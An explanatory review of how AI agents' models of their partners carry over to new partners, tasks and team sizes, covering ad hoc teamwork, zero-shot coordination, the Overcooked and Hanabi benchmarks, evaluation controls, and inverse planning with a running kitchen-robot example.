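# Carrying models of other agents over to new tasks and team sizes in multi-agent cooperation

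## What carrying over a model of another agent means

An agent that works with others does better when it can anticipate them. It needs a partner model to do this, which is a representation of another agent that it uses to predict what that agent will do or to choose a response. People form such models without trying, but a robot or program has to learn them or get them from a programmer. It usually learns them in a single setting, with one set of rules and one fixed team. Researchers study how much of a partner model remains useful when an agent carries it over to a different setting.

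A kitchen robot might spend a month helping one woman make onion soup. It learns that she slides the chopped onions to the left end of the counter for it to collect, that she walks fast and does not step aside, and that she never touches tomatoes. She might then move house, or start making curry in the same kitchen, or her brother might move in and start cooking too.

How much of the robot's knowledge carries over depends partly on the form in which the robot stored it. "She turns left at the fridge" is no use in a new kitchen, but if the robot stored "she takes the shortest route to the stove", it can work out her route from the new floor plan. Both descriptions fitted everything the robot saw in the old kitchen, so it could not tell which was right. Researchers say that the answer is then not identifiable. The tomatoes may also matter more for the curry than they did for the soup. And a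 woman who never steps aside may start to when she shares the kitchen with a brother who never does either.

Researchers call the robot the ego agent, meaning the agent they train or study. The woman and her brother are its partners or teammates, and in a competitive game they would be its opponents.

### What a partner model may contain

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and predicts some property of that agent. The property may be the agent's next action, a goal, a plan or a label such as "aggressive". The properties below are ordered roughly from most to least task-specific.

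The most task-bound kind of model is a table of actions, which records how often the partner did each thing in each situation. The classic version, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and keeps one running tally of the other player's moves. Later versions keep a separate tally for each recent history, so a model that uses the last *n* observations, each with *m* possible values, needs up to *m*ⁿ tallies. A bigger problem for carrying the model over is that a table has no entry for a situation that has never come up, and as Albrecht and Stone point out, methods of this kind may lack any way to extrapolate to one. A programmer can add a measure of similarity so that the model uses its prediction for the nearest known case, but this works only if the measure still makes sense in the new kitchen.

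A convention carries over a little more widely. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, follow the philosopher David Lewis in treating a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, the pair happened to settle on the left end of the counter, though the right end would have worked just as well. This convention will carry over to any kitchen with a similar counter.

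A goal or reward carries over even more easily. The robot works out what the woman is trying to achieve, assumes that she acts sensibly towards it, and predicts her behaviour in a new situation from what would serve that goal there. This relies on an assumption of good sense that people regularly violate. Goals also include preferences that are not part of the official task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player in a cooking game who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, although onion soup earns more. An agent trained only with reward-seeking partners ignored the tomatoes and ruined the soups by mixing in onions.

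Beliefs are harder to place in this order. The woman's belief that the plates are in the left cupboard explains why she opens the wrong door, but it stops being relevant once she moves house. She keeps her belief that rice takes twenty minutes, whichever kitchen she uses. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to use them in reasoning.

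Skill level covers how fast she works, how often she burns things and what she cannot do at all. The last item is her general disposition, such as whether she is patient, bossy or cautious. This applies almost anywhere but predicts very little, since nobody can tell from her impatience which cupboard she will open next. Across the whole list, the items that carry over best tend to be the least useful for predicting her next move.

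Many systems bundle these contents together, often as a type, which is a complete specification of how some kind of partner behaves. The ego agent holds a set of types and, after each observed action, shifts its belief towards the types that made that action likely. According to Albrecht and Stone, this can work after only a few observations if the partner's true type, or something close to it, is in the set. If it is not, the predictions can be wrong, and the agent cannot tell this from its beliefs. More recent systems replace the explicit set with an embedding, a list of numbers inside a neural network that summarises how the partner has behaved.

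### Four kinds of change

Four changes can come between learning a partner model and using it:

- **A new partner in the same task.** The woman goes on holiday and her neighbour makes the onion soup.
- **The same partner in a new task.** She moves house, or switches to curry.
- **A new partner and a new task together.** The robot goes to work for a stranger in another town.
- **A different number of teammates.** Her brother joins. If the two choose their actions independently, the robot can keep a separate model of each; if they plan together, it needs a model of the pair.

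Shih and colleagues treat the first two as separate axes of generalisation. The meaning of "new task" varies, because a task has several parts: the reward, the rules and the starting situation. For Shih and colleagues, a new task has a new reward, but the possible situations, the actions and their effects stay the same. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) keep the reward and the effects of actions fixed and change the starting situation, in particular the layout, meaning the arrangement of walls and objects. Success at one kind of new task is no evidence of success at the other, so a robot that copes with a rearranged kitchen may still fail when it has to cook a different dish.

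Most research has studied the first change. Jha and colleagues describe earlier work on cooperation with unfamiliar partners as focused mainly on new partners in a single task, and Shih and colleagues found little work that used existing conventions to adapt to new settings. Descriptions of test suites reflect this focus. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven suites and datasets, with one column for unseen partners and another for unseen tasks or layouts, but none for a familiar partner in an unfamiliar task. Researchers probably focus on new partners partly for convenience. They can produce a new simulated partner by rerunning the same training program from a different random start, whereas a new task takes design work, and methods that train against many partners need a fresh set for each task.

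The four changes also test different things. When the woman moves house, the change tests whether the robot's model of her still holds. When the neighbour takes over, the robot is no longer working with the person it modelled, but its general ability to model cooks can still carry over, including which habits to watch for and how much to conclude from one dropped spoon. A robot may have a model that still holds without having this general ability, or the reverse. In a middle case, the robot keeps its old models as a library and picks the one that best fits the newcomer. A robot that keeps out of everyone's way may do tolerably with strangers without modelling anyone, so a good score with a new partner does not by itself show that the robot modelled anyone.

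### The basic terms in a two-button game

A small game is enough to define most of the vocabulary. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with a left button and a right button. Each presses one without knowing which the other presses. If both press left or both press right, each gets a point. Otherwise, neither does.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here a policy is a single number, the probability of pressing left. If the partner presses left 70 per cent of the time, always pressing left earns 0.7 points a round on average, always pressing right earns 0.3, and any mixture earns something in between. Always pressing left is therefore the best response, the policy that earns the most with this partner. If both players always press left, neither has a reason to change, and the same holds if both always press right. A convention is whichever of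 these two a pair settles on.

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Both copies learn to press the same button, so they score a perfect 1 together. A second agent, trained the same way from a different random start, is just as likely to settle on the other button. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, any one pair in this game scores 1 or 0, and the average over many pairs is 0.5, the same as choosing at random. One common remedy is to train the ego agent with a partner population, a set of varied simulated partners, so that it meets more than one convention.

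Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use ten levers instead of two buttons, which lowers the expected score for strangers to 0.1. They then reduce the reward for one lever to 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that still give a reward of 1. Strangers do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because both can identify it as the only one that differs, and a certain 0.9 is better than a one-in-nine chance of 1.

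A zero-shot test uses a new partner or task with no prior practice on it. A few-shot test allows a small, stated amount of practice or observation. The difference is large in the button game. At the first press, the players have no information to guide their choice, but if the ego agent correctly models its partner as always pressing the same button, it can predict the partner's later presses after one round.

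The reward might now change so that the players score by pressing *different* buttons. If the partner is a machine with its left button jammed down, the ego agent's model of it is still perfect, but the response the agent learned is now wrong. If the partner is a person who has understood the new rule, the model may be wrong too, because she may switch buttons. A partner model can therefore keep predicting well while the behaviour built on it fails. If an experiment reports only the final score, readers cannot tell this from a failure of the model.

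### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Much of the work on unfamiliar partners addresses one of two research problems. The first is ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests language models as teammates, traces the idea back to Bowling and McCracken in 2005. Stone and colleagues give the example of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist, with no common language and no idea who has a phone or knows first aid. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define the problem by three assumptions: the ego agent cannot arrange anything with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and all of them share an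 objective. The evaluation that Stone and colleagues proposed draws a random task and random teammates on every trial. They allowed for a domain with only one task, and much of the later research has studied only that special case. They also listed team size among the things that could vary. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022) use the name open ad hoc teamwork for the version in which teammates come and go.

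In zero-shot coordination, introduced by Hu and colleagues, several designers build agents separately and cannot agree on strategies. The problem is to find a learning rule they can all adopt so that their agents cooperate well when they first meet. Each agent sees no record of its partner's behaviour and has no time to adjust, but it may assume that the partner was built for the same situation, which an ad hoc teammate may not have been. It therefore needs no model of any particular partner. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, while Jha and colleagues reserve the term for partners trained with the same algorithm from a different random start. Under the latter definition, a good result may show only that an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar partners trained the same way.

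### Two test games: Overcooked and Hanabi

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that has since become a standard test. Two cooks move around a small kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. At each timestep a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever it is facing. Onions and dishes never run out. If both cooks head for the same square, neither moves, a rule that *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) spells out. Carroll and colleagues count the points over 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. They designed five layouts, which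 recur throughout the literature:

| Layout | What it demands of the cooks |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight shared space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing the job that suits each cook's position |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Working out a joint plan, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
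| Counter Circuit | Noticing that it is quicker to pass onions over the counter than to carry them round |

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained with a separate human imitator did better with that program. Carroll and colleagues explain why the same weakness does less harm in competitive games like Go, where one side gains when its opponent blunders. In their example, an agent that planned for 3 points gets 7 after its opponent's mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent plans for 8 points, but its partner makes an unexpected move and both end up with 1.

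Changing the layout is the easiest way to pose a new task in Overcooked, because the rules and the reward stay the same. Agents trained on one layout often fail on a slight variation of it. Some later versions add tomatoes and several recipes. *OvercookedV2* (2025) adds layouts in which the cooks have different information and arbitrary conventions do not work well. According to Jing and colleagues, each cook in this version sees only part of the kitchen, starting positions are random, the requested recipe changes after every correct delivery, and a wrong delivery loses points. In the original game, a cook can see everything its partner does and has to guess only what the partner intends.

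Hanabi is a card game that is difficult because players can see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). Two to five players work as a team with a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points.

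On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next one needed on its stack, it stays there, and completing a stack also recovers a token. If not, the card is lost and the team loses one of its three lives.

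Players draw a new card after playing or discarding. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three players and four cards in a larger game, so going from three players to four changes the hand size as well as the team size.

There are too few tokens to identify every card outright, so good players read meaning into the choice of hint. Suppose the red stack is empty and one player tells another, who holds a red 1, only that the card is red. The second player cannot see the number, but can reason that nobody would use a token on that card unless it were playable now. Groups build elaborate conventions on such reasoning, and so do programs. Hu and colleagues found a trained agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first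 card", paired with another that took the same hint to mean "play your second". Across twelve agents that differed in random start and network design, the average score was 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Their method, other-play, shuffles the colours independently for each player during training, so that agents cannot give a particular colour a private meaning. It raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged.

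Bard and colleagues proposed a few-shot test for cooperation with strangers after a little time to adapt. The ego agent first receives ten games that its future teammates played among themselves, then joins them for one. Hanabi scores from different papers are not always comparable. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but Hu and colleagues let such teams keep their points in games with human players.

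## How transfer is tested

To test whether a partner model carries over, researchers train an agent under one set of conditions and score it under another. They choose what to keep out of training, who plays the partner and what to measure, and each choice affects what a good score can mean.

### Choosing what to hold out

Researchers call something held out if the agent meets it only in the test. They can hold out partners, layouts, rewards or team sizes, and the result is easiest to interpret when only one of these changes. *PACT* (2025), which trains agents to work in mixed groups, forms its test groups the same way as its training groups and changes only the pool of teammates. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) tests robots that chase evaders and changes three things at once: the teammates are unfamiliar, the obstacles are in new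 places, and teammates come and go. A second version keeps the new teammates and obstacle positions but fixes the numbers at three pursuers and two evaders, so comparing the two versions gives some idea of how much the changing membership matters.

A test kitchen described as new may differ little from the training kitchens. Jha and colleagues generate each training kitchen by keeping only the walls of one of the five standard Overcooked layouts and placing onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random. If all of these land in the same places as in a held-out kitchen, the program draws again. This keeps exact copies of the test kitchens out of training but allows near-copies, and the agent has already seen the walls of any held-out standard kitchen.

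Held-out partners raise the same problem. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) held out two partners trained in the same way as the others. Jing and colleagues made their test partners more different from their training partners. All their training partners learned by reinforcement, while all the partners in their main tests follow scripts. *ConventionPlay* (2026) also uses hand-coded test partners, built independently of any training population. One of them copies its partner's move, but only if it is one of the few moves it can make.

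The choice among candidate partners also matters, because easy partners would inflate every method's score. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selects 12 test partners per layout, from 24 candidates in one game and 60 in another. The ego agent plays ten episodes with each partner, five in each role, because the roles may differ in difficulty when players see only part of the game.

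### Who plays the partner

The easiest partner to test with is another trained agent. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for tests with people, because if agents from two runs of the same program cannot cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else. A low cross-play score is therefore more informative than a high one. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds a harder version that pairs agents from different training methods.

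With a scripted partner, the experimenter knows what the partner is trying to do and can check the ego agent's model against it. But the scripted partner may complete the task without the ego agent's help. On four of the six familiar layouts in Jing and colleagues' benchmark, the trained agents scored 40 with the most self-sufficient scripted partner, while an agent that acted at random scored between 35 and 40 with the same partner.

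A third option is a network that imitates recorded human play. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released, which cover only the five standard layouts. Such imitators are therefore least reliable on new layouts, which are the ones a transfer test most needs them to handle.

Real people are the most convincing test partners and the most expensive. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people, who played short games with six different agents in random order. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* has each participant play with seven agents on five layouts, for a total of 35 episodes. It also counts blocked moves per delivery and has participants rate how fluent the teamwork felt. In both experiments, the person and the agent have not played together before. Testing whether an agent's model of a particular person carries over would require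 bringing that person back for a different task.

### The two-by-two design

Crossing familiar and new partners with familiar and new tasks gives four conditions:

| | Familiar task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | Has the agent learned to work with this partner at all? | Does its model of this partner still help? |
| **New partner** | Can it cope with strangers at a job it knows? | Can it cope with strangers at a job it does not know? |

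Zhang and colleagues fill all four cells in a cooperative foraging game, but many tests leave out the top-right cell. Jing and colleagues test new partners in familiar layouts on one track and in new layouts on another. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge also pairs new partners with new layouts.

A good score in the bottom-right cell cannot show that the agent carried over a model of its partner, because it had never met that partner. It may have carried over a general ability to read partners, or it may just be good at the task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) deals with part of this problem by first giving each language model the task to do alone, with all the facts, and then scoring its teamwork only on tasks it passed. This keeps a model's inability to do a task from being mistaken for bad teamwork, but skill at the task can still be mistaken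 for good teamwork.

A bad score is also ambiguous. *OvercookedV2* reports that in the original Overcooked, agents fail with new partners largely because they encounter situations they never saw in training. An unfamiliar partner leads the agent into such situations, where it may play badly even if it understands the partner well.

The top-right cell also needs a comparison. An experimenter can compare a familiar partner with a new one in the same new task, but the familiar partner may be easier to work with for other reasons. The experimenter can control for this by training several agents, so that each partner is familiar to some and new to others. It is often simpler to keep the same partner and change what the agent knows about them.

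### The wrong-partner control

In an invented example, a kitchen robot has watched a woman make soup and now has to make curry with her. It scores 50 with no information about her, 52 with a profile of her neighbour built from watching the neighbour make soup, and 65 with the woman's own profile. Her profile raises the score by 15 points, but 2 of those come from having any cook's profile, so only 13 are specific to her. Without the neighbour's profile for comparison, an experimenter would credit all 15 points to the robot's knowledge of the woman.

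Researchers who adapt language models to individual users already use this control. *Less Is Personal* (2026) points out that a user's profile can help simply by serving as a worked example of the task, so it compares the profile separately with no profile and with matched records of other users. It counts a gain over the other users' records only if the profile also beats no profile, because a harmful profile can look good beside a worse one. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) tested trait profiles of game partners in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* and found that generic profiles brought little benefit.

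The wrong profile can also mislead the model, and comparing the two profiles then overstates how much the right one helps. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues measured this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026), using a task in which a model sorts news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. Accuracy was 10.1 percentage points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's. But a random user's articles were usually about other things, and using them reduced accuracy to 7.9 points below that of a model trained without any history. The user's own history raised accuracy only 2.3 points above that model's. Its advantage over artificial histories that matched it in category and were similar in wording was 0.9 points.

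The choice of no-information condition also matters. When Romanova and colleagues hid the history from a model that had trained with one, the user's own history seemed to be worth 4.8 points, about twice its value when compared with a model trained without histories. The advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was 3.2 points for users who appeared in training, but 0.65 for users who did not, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The users were not teammates, but tests of partner models can mislead in the same ways. In a test of a cooking robot, the neighbour whose profile is used for comparison should have cooked similar things in the same kitchen, and the robot that gets no profile should have trained without one.

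Even a profile of the right people can make a simulation worse in a new task. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) transferred profiles of human behaviour between families of economic games, and in one case the simulation was clearly worse with the transferred profile than without any profile.

If the right profile does no better than the wrong one, the agent may have failed to use it, or the partner may behave differently in the new task. Testing separately whether the partner behaves consistently across tasks helps to decide between these explanations. *AgentHabit* (2026) tests this for language-model agents on 86 everyday tasks. It builds a profile of each agent from a random half of the tasks and looks for the closest profile from the other half. The closest profile belonged to the same model 90 per cent of the time,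 so those agents had habits that a model of the partner could have carried over.

### Reward, prediction and probes

Joint reward is the most common measure and the team's objective, but it combines the partner model's contribution with the ego agent's skill, the partner's skill and luck. It helps to compare the reward with a reference point. For example, *RecBayes* (2025) follows a procedure from Stone and colleagues that scores the original team, then replaces a random member with the agent under test and scores the team again. The difference measures how much the newcomer lowers the team's score, but doesn't explain the cause.

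Accuracy in predicting the partner is a more direct measure of whether the agent's model transfers. The experimenter can score forecasts on recorded games, where a bad forecast cannot change what happens next, and compare them with a simple rule such as always guessing 50 per cent. High accuracy does not show that the agent acts on its forecasts. Accuracy also depends on the partner. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent's predictions were more accurate for people who played better.

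A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether some fact about the partner can be read from the agent's internal state. Zhang and colleagues used one to identify whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it grew more accurate as the episode went on. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) probes for partners' abilities in a similar way. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent may never use it. Experimenters can test whether it does by altering the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which studies components of language models, requires the effect to exceed that of matched controls, such as a random change of the same size. In a transfer test, the probe should also be used on the new task without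 retraining, because a retrained probe could succeed even if the agent stored the information in a different form.

These measures can disagree in either direction. In the button game, the agent modeled its partner correctly but responded wrongly once the reward changed. The kitchen robot may have a bad reason for expecting the woman at the stove and still be right to stay away.

### Good play with bad forecasts

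*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated play from prediction in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. Both players choose a place simultaneously. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. Most live tests ran for 20 matches of 50 rounds.

Three of the opponent programs follow simple habits, such as repeating a choice that won and dropping one that lost. Three others model the player at increasing depth. The first tracks how often the player picks each place, and the deeper ones model a player who is also learning. For these three, the experimenters know the exact probability of the program's next choice and its beliefs about what the player will do, so they can separately score a language model's payoff, its forecasts and its reports of the opponent's beliefs.

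Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was first trained on examples of good replies. Before this training, it lost to the deepest of the three reasoning programs by an average of 13.5 points a match when seeking and 14.4 when hiding. Afterwards, it won by 2.3 points when seeking and lost by only 1.2 when hiding. Against a new opponent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

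A second version, trained to state its reading of the opponent before choosing, also played better in both roles. On six recorded matches, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, down from 0.168 before training, but a constant guess of 50 per cent would have had an error of only 0.052. Play can improve even when forecasts are bad because there are only two choices, so a forecast of 95 per cent leads to the same move as a true probability of 55 per cent. In one small reinforcement-learning run, measured on six matches, the seeker's score improved from −13.67 to −4.33 while its accuracy in predicting the opponent fell from 70 to 60 per cent.

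Training on the probabilities themselves cut the model's error from 0.081 to 0.010, as long as the model also received a description of the opponent's type and settings. On a fresh set of matches, the error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it. A further round of training left the description out of half the examples. Forecasts made without the description then had about a third less error than after a round that always included it, but forecasts for the simplest reasoning program got worse.

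Xie and colleagues then ran a test much like the wrong-partner control on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded. In 54 decisions from recorded matches, the model received its own estimate of the opponent's belief, the true belief, or a belief from another match. It chose the best reply 36 times with its own estimate and 52 times with the true belief. Compared with the true belief, its own estimate raised the expected loss per decision by 0.19 points, and the belief from another match raised it by 0.30 points. GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using correct information about its opponent than at inferring it. In a separate set of 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's belief were less accurate than a constant guess.

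When the experimenters replaced true beliefs with borrowed ones for a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, 62 of its 600 choices changed, but its forecasts were not clearly better with the true beliefs. The model would have passed a test that only checked whether the information affected its behaviour. Because the game never changes, the results don't directly show whether a model of another agent carries over to a new task, but the same three-way comparison would work there.

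### Few tests score a forecast of a real person

When the opponent is a program, the experimenter can look up the right answer, but a forecast about a person has to be compared with what that person does. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) checked how often researchers make this comparison. They use "social world model" for the component that predicts how another person will respond to a proposed move. A direct test of one must meet three conditions: the system or the experimenter chooses the move, a real person responds, and the experiment scores a forecast of that response that took the move into account.

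The first condition matters because patterns in recorded behaviour may not be causal. For example, negotiators may make concessions when they already expect agreement. A model trained on transcripts would learn that agreement follows concessions, and might wrongly predict that a concession would rescue a failing negotiation.

Jiang and Wang collected 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and could classify the main evaluation in 106. Of these, 25 tested whether the system could infer what another agent currently thinks or feels, 40 measured success at the task, and 32 tested predictions of what follows actions in recorded data. Only 9 measured a real person's response to a move that the system or experimenter had chosen, and only 2 of those met all three conditions. Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the collection's 25 language-model papers and found none that met all three. Carroll and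 colleagues' work on Overcooked does not meet them because it predicted human actions from the game state alone, so it could not test whether the forecast depended on the agent's proposed move.

The counts describe this collection and may not hold for the whole field. Language models proposed the first classifications, and an author who knew the hypothesis reviewed them. A second author, who had not seen the classifications, agreed on 7 of the 9 decisive grades and identified the same two direct tests. Both tests turned up only in a late search for such studies, so there may well be others.

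One of the two, by Soh and colleagues in 2020, is close to a transfer test. Participants watched a robot succeed or fail at randomly assigned tasks and then rated how far they would trust it on other tasks. The researchers scored forecasts of those ratings for people held out of the training data and, in a separate analysis, for held-out tasks. The forecasts were of trust, not action, but they did use people's responses on some tasks to predict their responses on others. In the other study, Mandel and colleagues in 2014 chose the next step in a tutoring game at random and forecast what the learner would do. The forecasts improved on held-out data while the reward from the teaching policy chosen with them fell, which is a reason not to judge a model by its forecasts alone.

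For language models, Jiang and Wang propose a negotiation experiment that nobody has yet run. At a fixed point in the conversation, the system would toss a coin to decide whether to concede one item or repeat its offer with a justification. Beforehand, three predictors would each give a probability that the person accepts, one based only on the conversation, another only on the move, and the third on both. The third would have to outperform each of the others, because a predictor can do well just by relying on the fact that concessions usually work, without having learned anything about this person. To test transfer, the experiment would also need to give the predictor a history from an earlier, different negotiation with the same person, and compare the results with those it gets from somebody else's history.

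## What behaviour in one task reveals about behaviour in another

A partner's behaviour depends on the task as well as on the partner. A woman cooking with a robot might carry the soup pot to the left because she wants hot soup, believes the stove is on the left, and is strong enough to carry a full pot that far. If the stove moves, a robot that knows her goal, beliefs and abilities can work out what she will do, but one that has only copied her policy cannot.

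The robot can see only her behaviour, though, and has to infer the rest. Psychologists call this inverse planning, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning when they want to recover a reward. Economists have a similar problem. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody can work out the effect of a new tax on financial trades from how investors trade now without knowing what those investors want.

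### Running a planner backwards

A planner takes a goal and an environment and works out what to do. In inverse planning, the observer looks for the goals that would have led a planner to the actions somebody actually took. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used this to infer an agent's goal and then predict what it would do in new situations. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the inference as Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

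P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is how likely each goal seemed beforehand. The term before it says how well each goal predicts the actions, and to calculate it the observer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to pick better actions but sometimes slip:

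P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

Q is the total reward the partner can expect if she takes the action and acts sensibly afterwards. β measures how consistently she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. With only two actions, the probability that she picks the better one depends only on β times the difference between their Q values. If this product is 2.2, she picks the better action 90 per cent of the time, and if it is 4.4, 99 per cent. She is therefore less likely to make a mistake when it would lose her more reward.

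Even infants seem to reason roughly like this. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which babies of six to twelve months watched something move efficiently towards a goal. When the surroundings changed, the babies expected it to take the most efficient new route to the same goal.

Adults also use an agent's goal to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023), 150 people predicted the moves of a monster over several games, each in a new environment. The monster always wanted the same one of three things: blue trees, red ground or the player's own character. A model that predicted its moves from its goal matched people's predictions better than models that tracked which moves it had favoured. A mixture of the two kinds of model matched best, with an average weight of 0.87 on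 the goal. The game made goals easy to use, because the monster made no mistakes in pursuing its goal and the players knew the three possibilities. The goal model was also given the monster's true preference, so its good fit shows that people used the goal but doesn't show how they inferred it. In a separate comparison, a model that tests hypotheses about the monster's preferences best matched people's ratings of what it wanted.

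### The tomatoes on the left

In a kitchen, a robot's partner always goes left, where the tomatoes are. The robot initially thinks it equally likely that she likes tomatoes or that she likes the left. Each explanation predicts with probability 0.9 that she will go left. Whenever she does, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of both by 0.9, so the odds stay even however long the robot watches her in this kitchen.

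Then somebody moves the tomatoes to the right. The probability that she will go right is now 0.9 if she likes tomatoes and 0.1 if she likes left. The robot considers both explanations equally likely, so it predicts that she will go right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she does, the probability that she likes tomatoes rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the probability that she will go right next time becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

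| What the robot has seen | Belief that she likes tomatoes | Predicted chance that she goes right next |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of moves left, tomatoes still on the left | 50% | 10% |
| Tomatoes moved to the right, no move yet | 50% | 50% |
| One move right | 90% | 82% |
| Two moves right | 99% | 89% |

One move she made after the change was more informative than a thousand she made before it. A robot that had copied her policy would have assigned that move a probability of 10 per cent.

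The robot could have done better than 50 per cent on the first move with a better initial guess. If it had assumed that tomatoes were four times as likely as a preference for the left to explain the cook's choices, it would have predicted 74 per cent. That guess would have had to come from elsewhere, such as experience with other cooks.

The calculation also assumes that she knows where the tomatoes are. If she goes left after the move, she may like the left, or she may like tomatoes and not have noticed that they moved. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) handles such cases by inferring preferences, false beliefs and biases together. Several combinations often fit the few actions observed, and the model assigns a probability to each. This would keep the robot from ruling out too soon that she likes tomatoes.

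### What one kitchen leaves undetermined

Theorists have worked out how much ambiguity of this kind remains when the robot perfectly knows the policy of a person, whom they call the expert. Her reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) is the number of points she gets for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later points worth less.

In plain words, one expert in one environment leaves one number undetermined for every possible situation. Rolland and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that makes this exact for a noisily rational expert who takes every action at least occasionally. Pick any number *v*(*s*) for each situation. The following reward then explains her policy perfectly:

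*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that she takes action *a*, λ is her level of noise (1/β in the earlier formula), and *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′. The sum is over all possible next situations.

If every *v* is zero, only the first term remains, and the reward just favours what she usually does. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. It amounts to saying that she "likes left" in every situation, and in a new kitchen it is no better than a copied policy.

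Other choices of *v* move reward from one moment to another. If γ is 0.9 and *v* is 10 at the stove and 0 everywhere else, then compared with the trivial reward, she loses 9 points for any step that ends at the stove and gains 10 for any step that starts there. Since 10 points one step later are worth 9 now, the two cancel and her behaviour is unchanged. But the loss is tied to a particular action, such as stepping left from the sink. If the stove moves, the robot will still subtract 9 points for that step, with no later gain to cancel the loss, and will wrongly expect her to avoid it.

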